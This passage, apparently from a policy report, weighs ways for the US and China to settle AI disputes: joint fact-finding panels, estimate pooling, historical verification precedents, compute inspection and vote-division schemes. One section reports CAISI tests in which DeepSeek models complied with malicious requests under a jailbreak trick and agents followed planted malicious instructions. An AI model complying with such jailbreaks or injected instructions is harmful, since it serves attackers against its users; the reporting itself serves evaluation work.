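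Each government then names the same number of experts, perhaps four. They visit the data centre together, read the same files and interview the same engineers. The two teams do the calculation separately and then compare results, which helps them catch mistakes. Finally, the panel publishes what it agrees on and what it still disputes, with reasons. Even a panel that fails to settle the dispute might narrow it, for example from whether an American company broke the limit to what 20,000 chips were used for in March.

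The experts also need ground rules. CAO, the office that handles complaints about projects backed by two arms of the World Bank Group, has the parties in its mediations agree on how to handle the media, disclosure and confidentiality before they discuss the substance (*Joint Fact Finding*). An early leak would be especially harmful between governments, because each would have to defend a preliminary figure in public.

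The rule that experts follow the evidence rather than instructions would be the hardest to enforce. An expert who expects trouble at home for conceding a point will probably not concede it. The panel could protect its members somewhat by never publishing who took which position.

### Does joint fact-finding work?

Most of the evidence on joint fact-finding consists of case reports, often by the mediators who ran the process. They are good guides to running a panel but weak evidence that panels cause agreement, because parties willing to investigate together were probably more willing to settle in the first place. Supporters still make large claims for the method. *Joint Fact-Finding in Urban Planning and Environmental Disputes* calls it "emerging and very promising" and presents it as a way for groups with contradictory information to make fair, efficient and wise decisions.

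Joint fact-finding also has demanding conditions for success, which a Swiss method sheet, *Joint Fact Finding*, lists: extensive preparation, a highly skilled moderator, and a convener whom everyone involved accepts as the legitimate decision-maker, normally a government body. In a local dispute, that body can decide any questions the scientists leave open. The United States and China have no authority above them, so their agreement would need a rule for handling those questions.

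### Pooling two estimates

Suppose the American estimate is 0.8 ± 0.2 units and the Chinese estimate is 1.4 ± 0.3, where each margin is one standard deviation. If the errors are independent and neither estimate is biased, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The American weight is 1/0.2² = 25 and the Chinese weight is 1/0.3² ≈ 11.1, so

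pooled estimate = (25 × 0.8 + 11.1 × 1.4) / (25 + 11.1) ≈ 0.98

standard deviation = 1/√(25 + 11.1) ≈ 0.17

The governments' estimates began 0.6 units apart. They now share one estimate, but it is almost exactly at the limit of 1. If the errors are normally distributed and there is no other reason to favour either answer, the chance that the company exceeded the limit is about 46 percent.

The *burden of proof*, meaning which side must prove its case and how convincingly, now decides the dispute. If China must show that the company probably exceeded the limit, the company is cleared. If the company must show with 95 percent confidence that it stayed within the limit, it fails, because it would need a pooled estimate below about 0.73. China would need an estimate above 1.27 to prove a violation with the same confidence. If the estimate falls between those figures, the side that bears the burden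 loses. The founders should therefore take as much care over this rule as over the panel.

The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If both estimates were unbiased, a gap of 0.6 or more would appear only about one time in ten, so the experts should look for a mistake before averaging the estimates. The table shows how much a correction could matter.

| What the experts find | Pooled estimate | Chance the run exceeded the limit |
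|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 0.98 | 46% |
| The US estimate omitted 0.2 units of restarted work | 1.12 | 77% |
| The Chinese estimate included 0.3 units of customer work | 0.89 | 26% |
| The US margin is 0.1, not 0.2 | 0.86 | 7% |

The last row also shows that a government can cheat by exaggerating the precision of its own figure, which pulls the pooled estimate towards it. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to calculate margins of error.

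The two estimates may also share an error, which averaging can't remove. In this example, both governments assume that the chips achieved 40 percent of their top speed. If the chips actually achieved 45 percent, both estimates should be an eighth higher, and the pooled figure should be about 1.1.

Missing records are worse than random errors, because a company chooses what to withhold. The dispute is over 150,000 chips that Washington says were serving customers. Every 50,000 of them that were training instead would add 0.2 units to the company's total. The panel could count any chip without records as a training chip. The company would then need records showing that at least 100,000 of the chips were serving customers to keep its total at or below 1.

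A panel is most useful when it produces new evidence, so pooling the governments' opening estimates is a fallback. If the experts could count the chips together and measure the total to within 0.05 units, their measurement would get 92 percent of the weight in the combined estimate, and the original estimates would hardly matter.

### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The warships sank a trawler and killed two fishermen, and for several days Britain and Russia seemed close to war. Instead, they agreed to set up a commission of inquiry under the 1899 Hague Convention. The convention recommended such inquiries only for disputes involving "neither honour nor vital interests", but this one clearly involved both.

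The commission had five admirals, from Britain, Russia, the United States, France and Austria-Hungary. They reported in February 1905, about four months after the shooting. The majority found that there had been no torpedo boats and that the Russian commander had not been justified in opening fire. The Russian member disagreed. The commission softened its criticism by adding that its findings did not discredit the commander's military ability or humanity. Russia accepted the outcome and paid about £66,000 in compensation.

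The Dogger Bank inquiry is an encouraging precedent for fact-finding on a security matter, but less so for a panel split equally between two sides. The neutral members were essential, because the British and Russian admirals would probably have split one to one without them. The inquiry may have helped most before it reached any findings, by giving both governments a respectable reason to wait. It didn't stop the Russian fleet, which left a few officers behind to testify and sailed on.

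### Measuring nuclear tests together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each could estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, but the Reagan administration considered these estimates too inaccurate for the United States to ratify the treaty. It wanted to measure Soviet explosions on site by the *hydrodynamic* method, which uses a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the size of the explosion.

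The two governments decided to test the methods. According to *Joint Verification Experiment*, their foreign ministers signed an agreement in 1988 under which both sides would measure, on site, one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The project was the first on which scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories worked together.

The Soviet explosion let seismologists check their method. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined two kinds of seismic wave and estimated 113 kilotons. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used four stations within about 750 kilometres of the site and estimated 118 kilotons. The estimates are within 5 percent of each other and well below the limit.

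The governments agreed on new verification procedures in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the negotiations changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. But they also accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty in seismic monitoring and then calling it a fatal flaw. Opponents of an agreement can exaggerate a margin of error, but a joint experiment makes that harder by measuring it.

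The United States and China could run a similar experiment for AI. A company in each country would train a model of known size while experts from both sides estimated the computation, using both the company's records and outside signs such as electricity use. The models could be small and outdated, so the companies would reveal little. China would then know how inaccurate its outside estimates tend to be, and might be able to reduce its margin of 0.3 without entering every American data centre. The experiment would be a good place to start because, unlike an inquiry into a suspicious run, it would not involve accusing anyone.

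### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals with secret nuclear programmes during their years of military rule. After civilian governments took over in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country's inspectors visit the other's facilities to check that the nuclear material there matches what the owner has declared. Each government appoints half of the governing commission.

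The agency has operated for 35 years, which makes it probably the best evidence that an equal-seat body can do routine technical work. Mutual visits give each country a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, since its own will soon need the same treatment. Making the visits routine also matters, because an annual visit doesn't imply an accusation the way a challenge inspection does.

The case is easier than a US–China one in two important ways. Argentina and Brazil had largely stopped fearing each other by the time they founded the agency, so its job was more to maintain trust than to create it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also check the same facilities and draw their own conclusions, so they might notice if the two countries overlooked each other's violations or failed to agree about one.

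Brazil has also shown how to limit access. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it was protecting its technology. The two sides agreed to keep the centrifuges partly hidden. Inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant without seeing the design of every machine inside. Similarly, experts may be able to count computation without seeing how a company designed its model.

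### American inspectors and Chinese audits

Only one of the four precedents is between Washington and Beijing, and it concerns company accounts. US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including Chinese ones. China obstructed these inspections for years. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (2022) describes a pilot inspection that the two sides agreed to in 2016 to build confidence. The PCAOB couldn't finish it because Chinese officials withheld or blacked out papers they said might contain state secrets or other sensitive information.

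In 2020 Congress passed a law under which Chinese companies would lose access to American stock markets if China kept the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors for three years in a row. In August 2022 China signed an agreement allowing full inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*, the law likely prompted the agreement.

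The Americans then tested the agreement on the files that China had guarded most closely. PCAOB (2022) reports sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. They chose, without Chinese input, two audit firms and eight audits to inspect, including audits of large state-owned companies. Inspectors read thousands of unredacted pages, interviewed everyone they asked to see, and took away two batches of documents. The agreement let China mark some material as "restricted data", which inspectors could view only in private, though they could keep what they needed to support their work.

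In May 2023 the PCAOB reported major deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. It later fined three China-based firms and four individuals $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

The two governments have always described the agreement somewhat differently. American officials emphasised their sole discretion and direct access. Beijing Review's *Fact Check* gives China's account, in which each country can inspect in the other's jurisdiction and the Americans obtain audit papers through the Chinese side. Winston & Strawn noted that Chinese regulators also expected to take part in interviews, and it warned that such differences could cause trouble. So far, the differing accounts have mainly allowed each government to tell its public that it kept control.

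The agreement has lasted, but suspicion remains. In September 2025 a PCAOB board member said in PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors* that inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm inspected. But about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States that year, most using auditors outside China, and the board member promised close scrutiny of this. Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told senators in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into whether access in China was really robust.

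That October, the PCAOB's chairman spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). It was the first such visit by a PCAOB chairman. The American side insisted that it would not lower its standards, and cooperation still depends on continued full access, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

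These inspections are not fully joint fact-finding, because the Americans choose the files and write the findings. They are relevant because China opened records it had once treated as secret. Secrecy rules alone are unlikely to explain the change, since the 2016 pilot failed even though both governments had agreed to it. The threat of losing American listings seems to have changed China's position. But two weeks before the agreement, five of China's largest state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Winston & Strawn interprets this as a likely sign that Beijing put data security ahead of the benefits of listing.

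An AI agreement could try to create similar leverage, for example by allowing a foreign model into the American or Chinese market only if the panel has seen its training records. But many American models are already unavailable in China, so this would put less pressure on Washington than on Beijing.

### One-sided tests of Chinese models

The US government already tests Chinese AI models without China's help. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests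 when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks.

These could be useful warnings for Chinese developers. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". Earlier in 2025, when several governments restricted DeepSeek on official devices, China's foreign ministry had accused them of politicising technology. Lutnick's presentation made it easy for Beijing to call the CAISI tests political too, whatever their technical quality.

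CAISI chose the models, the tests and the comparisons, and outsiders can't check a private benchmark. But there is a good reason to keep one private, since a developer can train a model on public questions and get a misleadingly high score. Both points matter in a later evaluation, from April 2026, in which CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against several American models. According to NIST, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led it by 81 percent to 74 on a public software benchmark, but by 78 to 44 on one that CAISI built.

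An American official might suspect that DeepSeek had prepared for the public test, and a Chinese official might suspect that CAISI had built a test that favoured American models. But OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 and 41 on the same tests, almost the same as DeepSeek, so the private benchmark may just be harder for weaker models. A joint panel could examine all three explanations.

Such a panel could also keep its questions secret. Each side would write half of them and deposit a digital fingerprint of its questions before seeing the models. After the test, both sides would reveal their questions, and the fingerprints would show that nobody had changed them.

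### Joint tests and shared terms

National institutes run tests together, but so far mostly among friendly countries. The international network that includes Singapore's institute tested AI agents jointly in 2025, and NIST lists a joint exercise by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. China was not among the network's founding members. Competitors can also test each other, much as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. But either company could have withdrawn with few consequences, and no agreed limit depended on what they found.

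The most relevant US–Chinese work is unofficial and more basic. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue that Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run since October 2019. Its 14 rounds have led to three reports on AI terminology. Xiao Qian, a deputy director at the Tsinghua centre involved, wants the two countries to support joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing.

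A panel couldn't begin without a shared glossary, though a glossary is a modest achievement after seven years. The panel's experts can't count "training runs" until they agree where one run ends and another starts, and the two governments don't even share a name for their AI dialogue. Scholars' definitions don't bind either government, but officials could easily adopt them because neither side would have to concede anything.

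### What the experts would need to see

To count computation, a panel needs an inventory of the chips and the scheduling logs, which record what each chip was doing and when. The experts might also need some of the code, because a job labelled as customer service could really be training. Code is more sensitive than logs because it could help a rival train models more cheaply.

The experts could check much of this without reading the code. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save fingerprints of the model during training. The company would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat a few short segments to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a company had falsified one segment in ten, repeating 30 random segments would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of exposing at least one false segment. Inspectors could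 do this inside the company's data centre, on computers that both sides had examined. This check would not reveal a separate run on undeclared chips, so the panel would still need the inventory.

To settle a dispute about what a model can do, the experts need to use it, preferably without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. They could query it from a terminal that doesn't let them copy it. The answers could also be dangerous, because a list of successful attacks on an American model would interest Chinese hackers, and vice versa. The panel might therefore keep only the test scores.

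The 1990 nuclear testing rules similarly allowed the testing country to use devices that kept the visitors' instruments from picking up information unrelated to the size of the explosion. The audit agreement restricted data and Brazil partly hid its centrifuges on the same principle, that visitors should get only what they need to answer the question.

The main disadvantage of a panel compared with an umpire is that its experts can still remember what they see. A Swiss professor who reads an American company's logs is a small risk, but a Chinese AI researcher who reads them may work for a competitor the next year. The agreement could exclude AI company employees from panels and bar members from joining an AI company for two years afterwards, but that would shrink an already small group of qualified people.

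### Panels in the three disputes

A panel, like an umpire, is best suited to the dispute over the training run. The audit inspectors completed eight audits in nine weeks, which suggests a well-prepared team could study one training run in a month or two. If the teams agreed that the run used 1.3 ± 0.05 units, Washington would find it hard to reject a figure that its own experts had signed. If they could narrow the estimate only to 0.98 ± 0.17, the burden-of-proof rule would apply.

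A panel could do less to settle a disagreement over next year's limit. It could test what models trained with 1 unit can do and estimate how much more dangerous a model trained with 4 units might be. These findings could bring the governments closer if they disagreed mainly because they expected different dangers. But if Washington accepted more risk in return for more benefit, better evidence might only make that difference clearer. The two sides could also agree to raise the limit to 2 units if models at the present limit pass tests written by both of the panel's teams.

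In the emergency, experts would miss the 72-hour deadline if they first had to negotiate a method and arrange visas. A standing panel with experts already in each country might confirm one simple fact in time. It would be more useful afterwards, when it could investigate whether the American request for a halt had been justified. The prospect of that investigation would give each government some reason not to raise false alarms or dismiss real ones. But a later inquiry would not undo whatever the model did while it kept running. In 1904, the Russian fleet similarly sailed on before the Dogger Bank inquiry met.

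Joint fact-finding does best on the question of who judges, because each government chooses half of the panel's experts. Like an advisory umpire, the panel reports only facts. It can't guarantee an answer, since the experts may split evenly. Adding a neutral member to secure a majority would bring back some of the governments' objection to outsiders.

The panel is weakest at protecting secrets, because the foreigners who see them come from the rival country. Past cases differ on whether governments had to be pressured to cooperate. Britain and Russia volunteered for their inquiry, while China opened its audit files under threat of a penalty. A routine schedule like the one between Argentina and Brazil would avoid the need to ask for consent in each case.

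Either government could still withhold records on security grounds, as China did in 2016. The rule for missing records would limit the damage, because the inquiry could continue without them. If an American company kept the logs for 50,000 chips secret, its total would rise by 0.2 units, and Washington could decide whether secrecy was worth that increase.

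## Dividing decisions between the two sides

The founders could agree in advance which government will decide each kind of issue, rather than rely on umpires or panels to help the two find an answer they can both accept. A *decision domain* is a class of decisions, such as those about testing methods or incident response, over which one side can have the final say. The other government may object but has no vote, so the body can't deadlock on that subject.

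The founders could divide decisions by location, with each government in charge of the laboratories in its own territory. They could divide them by subject, so that Washington might have the final say on training limits everywhere and Beijing on the release of models. Or they could give each government a fixed number of deciding votes to use on any subject, so that it can save them for the disagreements it cares about most.

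### Each side governs its own laboratories

A territorial split would be easy to agree on because it is close to what already exists. Washington decides whether and how to regulate American laboratories, and Beijing does the same for Chinese ones. But models don't stay in the country where they were trained, and a government that sees its rival speed up AI development will probably speed up too.

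The economist Amartya Sen proved that exclusive powers of this kind can make a group's preferences circular. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) considers rules for group decisions that accept any preferences the members might have, follow any preference they all share, and give at least two members the final say between at least one pair of options each. It shows that, for some preferences, any such rule produces a cycle, such as the group preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

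For example, each government decides whether its own laboratories train AI quickly or slowly. Each would most like to go fast while the other goes slowly, but both would rather go slowly together than race.

| Outcome | US ranking | China's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| US fast, China slow | 1st | 4th |
| Both slow | 2nd | 2nd |
| Both fast | 3rd | 3rd |
| US slow, China fast | 4th | 1st |

If each country has the final say over its own pace and both start slow, the United States prefers to speed up. Once it does, China prefers to speed up as well. Both would then prefer that both were slow, as they were at the start, but in practice they would probably stay fast because neither can improve its position by slowing down alone. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

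In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2019) say a choice imposes a "strong negative externality" if it moves somebody down at least two places in their own ranking. When the United States speeds up, China falls from its second choice to its fourth. When China follows, the United States falls from its first choice to its third. Saari and Petron proved that every member suffers this kind of harm at least once in every circle of Sen's kind, and that the circles disappear if members lose the final say whenever their choice would cause such harm.

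For an AI body, this means each government could set its own pace of training unless that badly hurt the other. But this exception would put the pace back among the joint decisions, where the two votes tie. Each government would also have a reason to exaggerate how badly the other's choice hurt it.

Their other solution is repetition. Suppose the four ranks are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points a year, and each government starts slow and then copies what the other did the year before. If both stay slow, each gets 3 points every year. If one speeds up for a year and then slows down again, it gets 4 points the first year but only 1 the next, because the other side is then fast. Compared with staying slow, it gains 1 point and then loses 2, so cheating is worthwhile only if it values next year less than half as much as this year.

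This *tit-for-tat* strategy needs no vote and no umpire, but each side must be able to see how fast the other is going. It also fails if a government believes one year's lead could be decisive, because then it hardly cares about the following year.

### Four commanders in Germany

After the Second World War, the Allies governed Germany through a joint council, with a territorial split as the fallback if the council could not agree. The European Advisory Commission's *Agreement on Control Machinery in Germany* (1944) gave the American, British and Soviet commanders supreme authority, "each in his own zone of occupation", and jointly "in matters affecting Germany as a whole". France joined them the following year. The commanders' Control Council had to meet at least once every ten days, its chair rotated, and its decisions had to be unanimous.

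The U.S. government's *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945) required General Eisenhower to carry out whatever the Council agreed. Where the Council had no agreed policy, he had to follow the instructions of his own Joint Chiefs of Staff in the American zone. Washington expected the other three powers to give their commanders similar orders.

The arrangement kept Germany governed when the Council disagreed, as it soon did regularly. According to the online collection German History in Documents and Images, the Allies eventually gave each zone "administrative sovereignty". A 1946 recommendation in the U.S. State Department files predicted that separate administration would produce separate states with different political philosophies and end trade between the zones.

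Much of this came true. In March 1948 the Soviet commander walked out of the Council, and it stopped functioning. In June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, and the Soviet Union blockaded the Western sectors of Berlin. By the end of 1949 there were two German states.

The voting rule was not solely to blame, because the Soviet Union and the West wanted very different Germanys. But a commander who could do as he liked in his own zone had less reason to compromise. Money also crossed the zone boundaries, as AI models cross borders. The Soviet Union had its own plates for printing the occupation currency, and the marks it issued circulated in the other zones.

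One small joint body, the Berlin Air Safety Centre, survived until 1990. Officers from all four powers ran it to keep aircraft from colliding over the city. Its task was narrow, and a collision would have hurt everybody. A US–China incident channel might survive a political break for the same reasons.

### Modules on the space station

The International Space Station combines divided jurisdiction with a tie-breaker. Under an agreement fifteen governments signed in 1998, each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals aboard. The space agencies try to run the station as a whole by consensus. If their main coordinating board can't agree in the time available, its NASA chair may decide.

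In some disputes, control over a module matters more than NASA's power to decide. In 2001 Russia took a paying American tourist, Dennis Tito, to the station despite NASA's objections. A more serious disagreement concerned a tunnel in the Russian module Zvezda that had been leaking air since 2019. By 2024 the two agencies disagreed about the cause and the danger. NASA worried that the tunnel might fail catastrophically, which the Russians considered unrealistic. Repairing the tunnel was up to Russia, and the Americans protected themselves by closing the hatch between the two halves of the station whenever cosmonauts opened the tunnel.

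The hatch is an attractive model for AI because a government that can't make the other side fix a problem can at least shut itself off from it. The United States could block a Chinese model from American networks without Beijing's permission. But software is much harder to contain this way, especially if anyone can download a copy.

The International Space Station's partners also depend on each other to run it. Russian engines help keep it in orbit and American solar arrays supply much of its power, so neither country can easily take its half and leave. This probably helped the partnership survive Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American and Chinese AI companies lack this reason to cooperate because they can work without each other, as the German occupation zones could.

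NASA's tie-breaking role on the International Space Station would be even harder to copy. The United States designed the station's management and paid for most of the work, and the other partners accepted its leadership. China is not a partner, and US law has largely barred NASA from working with China since 2011. China would be very unlikely to agree to a permanent American chair with the power to break ties.

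### Adjusted winner

Dividing decisions by subject lets each government give up what it cares about less. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a procedure for this called *adjusted winner*. Each side privately distributes 100 points among the topics according to how much it wants its way on each. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* applies the method to a divorcing couple's property, but notes that it also works for issues in a dispute.

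Suppose the two governments give these points:

| Topic | US points | China's points | Who gets it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | 35 | 15 | US |
| Testing methods | 25 | 15 | US |
| Incident response | 15 | 20 | China |
| Release of model weights | 15 | 30 | China |
| Inspector access | 10 | 20 | China |

Each topic goes to the side that values it more. The United States has 60 of its own points and China has 70 of its own, so China must give something back. The procedure takes first the topic on which China's points exceed the American ones by the smallest ratio. For incident response this is 20/15, or about 1.33, while for the other two it is 2. If China hands over a fraction *p* of incident response, the totals are equal when

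60 + 15p = 70 − 20p

p = 10/35 ≈ 0.29

The United States gets about 29 percent of incident response, and each side gets about 64 points in total. Splitting every topic evenly would have given each side only 50. If both sides were honest, neither would prefer the other's bundle, and no other division could make one better off without hurting the other.

Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) note in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that the agreement Jimmy Carter brokered between Israel and Egypt came very close to what the method would have recommended. This is only mildly encouraging, because scholars, not the two governments, assigned the points.

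#### Exaggerated points

Under this procedure, a government can gain by knowing the other's points. Suppose China declares its points honestly, but the United States guesses them and declares 16, 16, 21, 28 and 19, in the order of the table. The United States then has slightly more points than China on the first three topics and has to give China only 7 percent of incident response. Based on the governments' true preferences, the United States gets about 74 points and China about 51.

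China could do the same to an honest United States by declaring 32, 25, 16, 16 and 11. But if both try it at once, each outbids the other on the topics it cares about less.

| Who misstates their points | US gets (true points) | China gets (true points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64 | 64 |
| Only the US | 74 | 51 |
| Only China | 52 | 75 |
| Both | 36 | 36 |

An honest government always gets at least 50 of its own points, whatever the other declares. Aziz and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable rule for equal ratios, there are always pairs of declarations that neither side would want to change. These pairs achieve at least three-quarters of the best possible total. Strategic behaviour therefore needn't ruin the method, but the last row shows what can happen if each side's intelligence service thinks it has read the other side's list.

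#### Powers that don't divide

A 29 percent share of incident response is harder to define than a 29 percent share of a couple's retirement account. The United States could decide two incidents in every seven, or be in charge for about three and a half months of the year. It could also take one class of incidents, such as cyberattacks, if that class was worth about 29 percent of the topic to both sides. None of these arrangements helps much with a single catastrophe, because only one government will have the final say.

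If the governments refuse to split the topic, China could keep all of it, which would give China 70 points and the United States 60. Giving it to the United States would be less equal, with 75 points for the United States and 50 for China. Sun and Talmon propose selling some of the items that are hard to divide and sharing the proceeds. Governments could hardly auction the right to halt a model, but China could compensate the United States with something else that divides easily, such as extra inspections.

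The points also don't reflect how the value of one power in AI often depends on who holds the others. If the United States wins control over training limits and China wins control over inspector access, Beijing could send inspectors into American data centres and keep American inspectors out of its own. An American limit on Chinese training would then be hard to enforce.

The founders could treat limits and inspections as a single topic, worth 45 points to the United States and 35 to China. This would make the powers more coherent but leave the two sides less to trade, so each side's total would fall from about 64 points to 59. They would have to split the combined topic, with a quarter going to China.

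Defining each side's powers more narrowly might work better. The side in charge of "inspector access" could set the procedure for visits that both sides have already accepted, but could not order visits itself. The side in charge of training limits could choose next year's figure within an agreed range. Each government will give up the final say more readily if it knows the worst the other could do with it.

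The two countries would still argue over which of them should decide some cases. If a company wanted to publish the weights of a model that exceeded the training limit, the United States would call this a question about limits and China would call it a question about release. India and Pakistan similarly argued for years over whether disputes about dams should go to an engineer or a court.

### A budget of decisive votes

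The topics in adjusted winner are broad, and even within one topic, such as testing methods, a government may care a lot about one decision and not at all about the next. A vote budget lets each government choose how many votes to spend on each disagreement. The side that spends more wins, but then has fewer votes left for later disagreements.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) explains why this can work. Imagine two voters facing a yes-or-no decision. Each is for or against it, strongly or mildly, and all four possibilities are equally likely. Ideally, when they disagree, the voter who cares more would win, with a coin toss if they care equally. But if asked, both would always claim to care strongly.

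With ordinary votes, the two voters disagree half the time, and a coin toss settles the matter. In half of those disagreements, one voter cares more than the other, and that voter loses the toss half the time. So one decision in eight goes to the voter who cares less.

If 40 such decisions are linked, each voter must declare "strongly for" on exactly ten of them, "mildly for" on ten, and so on. A voter who claims to care strongly about a minor matter then has one fewer strong declaration to use on an important one. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that voters do best by being as truthful as the quotas allow, and that with enough decisions, almost every one comes out as it ideally should.

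The quotas force some false declarations, because a voter may feel strongly in favour of 13 proposals when the quota is ten. The resulting shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of linked decisions, so it would be about five times as large with four decisions as with 100.

#### Storable votes

Casella's *Storable votes* (2005) proposed a simpler version, using the European Central Bank as the example. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can save it for a later meeting. The side that casts more votes wins.

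With two voters and two meetings, each voter's only choice is whether to use the first vote or save it, because both cast everything they have left at the second meeting. If the importance of each decision is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a voter should use the first vote when the first decision's importance is above 0.5.

Half the time, one voter saves a vote and the other doesn't, and each wins one meeting outright. In the other half, they make the same choice, and a coin still settles any disagreement. Storable votes therefore remove only half of the ties, but they still raise each voter's expected gain over purely random decisions by an eighth, because people win more often when they care more. Casella proved that two voters benefit over any number of meetings, and that the relative benefit doesn't shrink as meetings are added. Columbia University's *Storable votes* reports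 that the strategies are hard to calculate for longer series, but that participants in experiments came remarkably close to the efficiency that theory predicts.

#### Why frontier AI fits badly

These results depend on there being many separate decisions of a similar kind. A US–China body might set one training limit a year, and emergencies might come once in five years or three times in a month. Neither government could know how many important disputes remained, so both would probably save votes for the worst one. A government that had already used its votes when the worst dispute came would be tempted to ignore the result.

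The decisions also affect each other, whereas in the models each decision is independent. For example, raising this year's training limit to 4 units changes what the governments will fight about next year. A known end date is another difficulty because, as Casella acknowledges, voters may want to renegotiate as it approaches.

Whoever writes the agenda could also exploit the vote budget. China might propose several measures it didn't care about to make the United States use up votes blocking them. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2010) studies committees whose members get one bonus vote on top of their ordinary ones. Its condition for guaranteed gains over majority voting applies when the order of proposals is set outside the committee. An AI body could fix its agenda a year ahead and limit how many new proposals each side can make.

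Budgets, which let each side decide a set number of disputes, would suit routine work much better. Over a year, officials might disagree forty times about test questions, reporting formats and inspection dates, and none of these disputes would be worth a crisis. Letting each side win the ones it cared about would avoid a lot of meetings.

### A joint laboratory without a voting rule

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) is the most ambitious proposal for sharing AI between the two countries. It proposes that the two governments merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and make the merged lab the best in the world. The proposal uses some of these divisions but leaves other decisions open.

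The argument for a joint laboratory starts from the fact that software costs almost nothing to copy. If the leader in an AI race shared its model, the other side would catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive military advantage. But neither government would believe a promise to share, because the other might keep a better model secret. A joint laboratory would solve this as long as it stayed ahead of everyone else, because both countries would already have the best model.

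The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one, each suited to its country's politics and values. Washington therefore wouldn't need Beijing's agreement about how the American version answers political questions. The governments would also get roughly equal shares of *inference compute*, the computing power used to run finished models, so neither country could run 10,000 times as many copies as the other.

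The two governments can't divide the base model between them. Goldstein and Salib give no rule for deciding when to start training it, how large to make it, which dangerous abilities to remove, or when it is safe enough to hand over. They also don't explain how the governments would split computing power between training and inference, or who would break a deadlock.

Suppose the American directors want to start the next training run in March and the Chinese directors want six more months of safety tests. If the run needs both sides' approval, as large runs do in the MIRI draft, it can't start until they agree. Waiting might be the safer default. But the joint laboratory prevents a race only while it has the best model, and six months could be long enough for a national laboratory to overtake it, which would restart the race.

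Giving each government the base model also raises Sen's problem. Each could adapt its copy for cyberattacks or remove safeguards that both had wanted, and might do so because it expected the other to. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that a shared laboratory would face less pressure to cut corners than two competing ones, but that pressure would return once each side had its own copy.

The founders could fill some of the gaps by dividing the decisions about the base model. One government might choose the size of the next training run within an agreed range, while the other chooses the safety tests the model must pass. They could swap roles for the following model, so each would have a reason to be reasonable while the other's turn was still to come.

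### Unequal votes

The philosopher William MacAskill avoids the tie in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by proposing a single international project whose members would invest in it and vote in proportion to their shares. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would also need the project's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 FLOP, the same limit as in the invented disputes.

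The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

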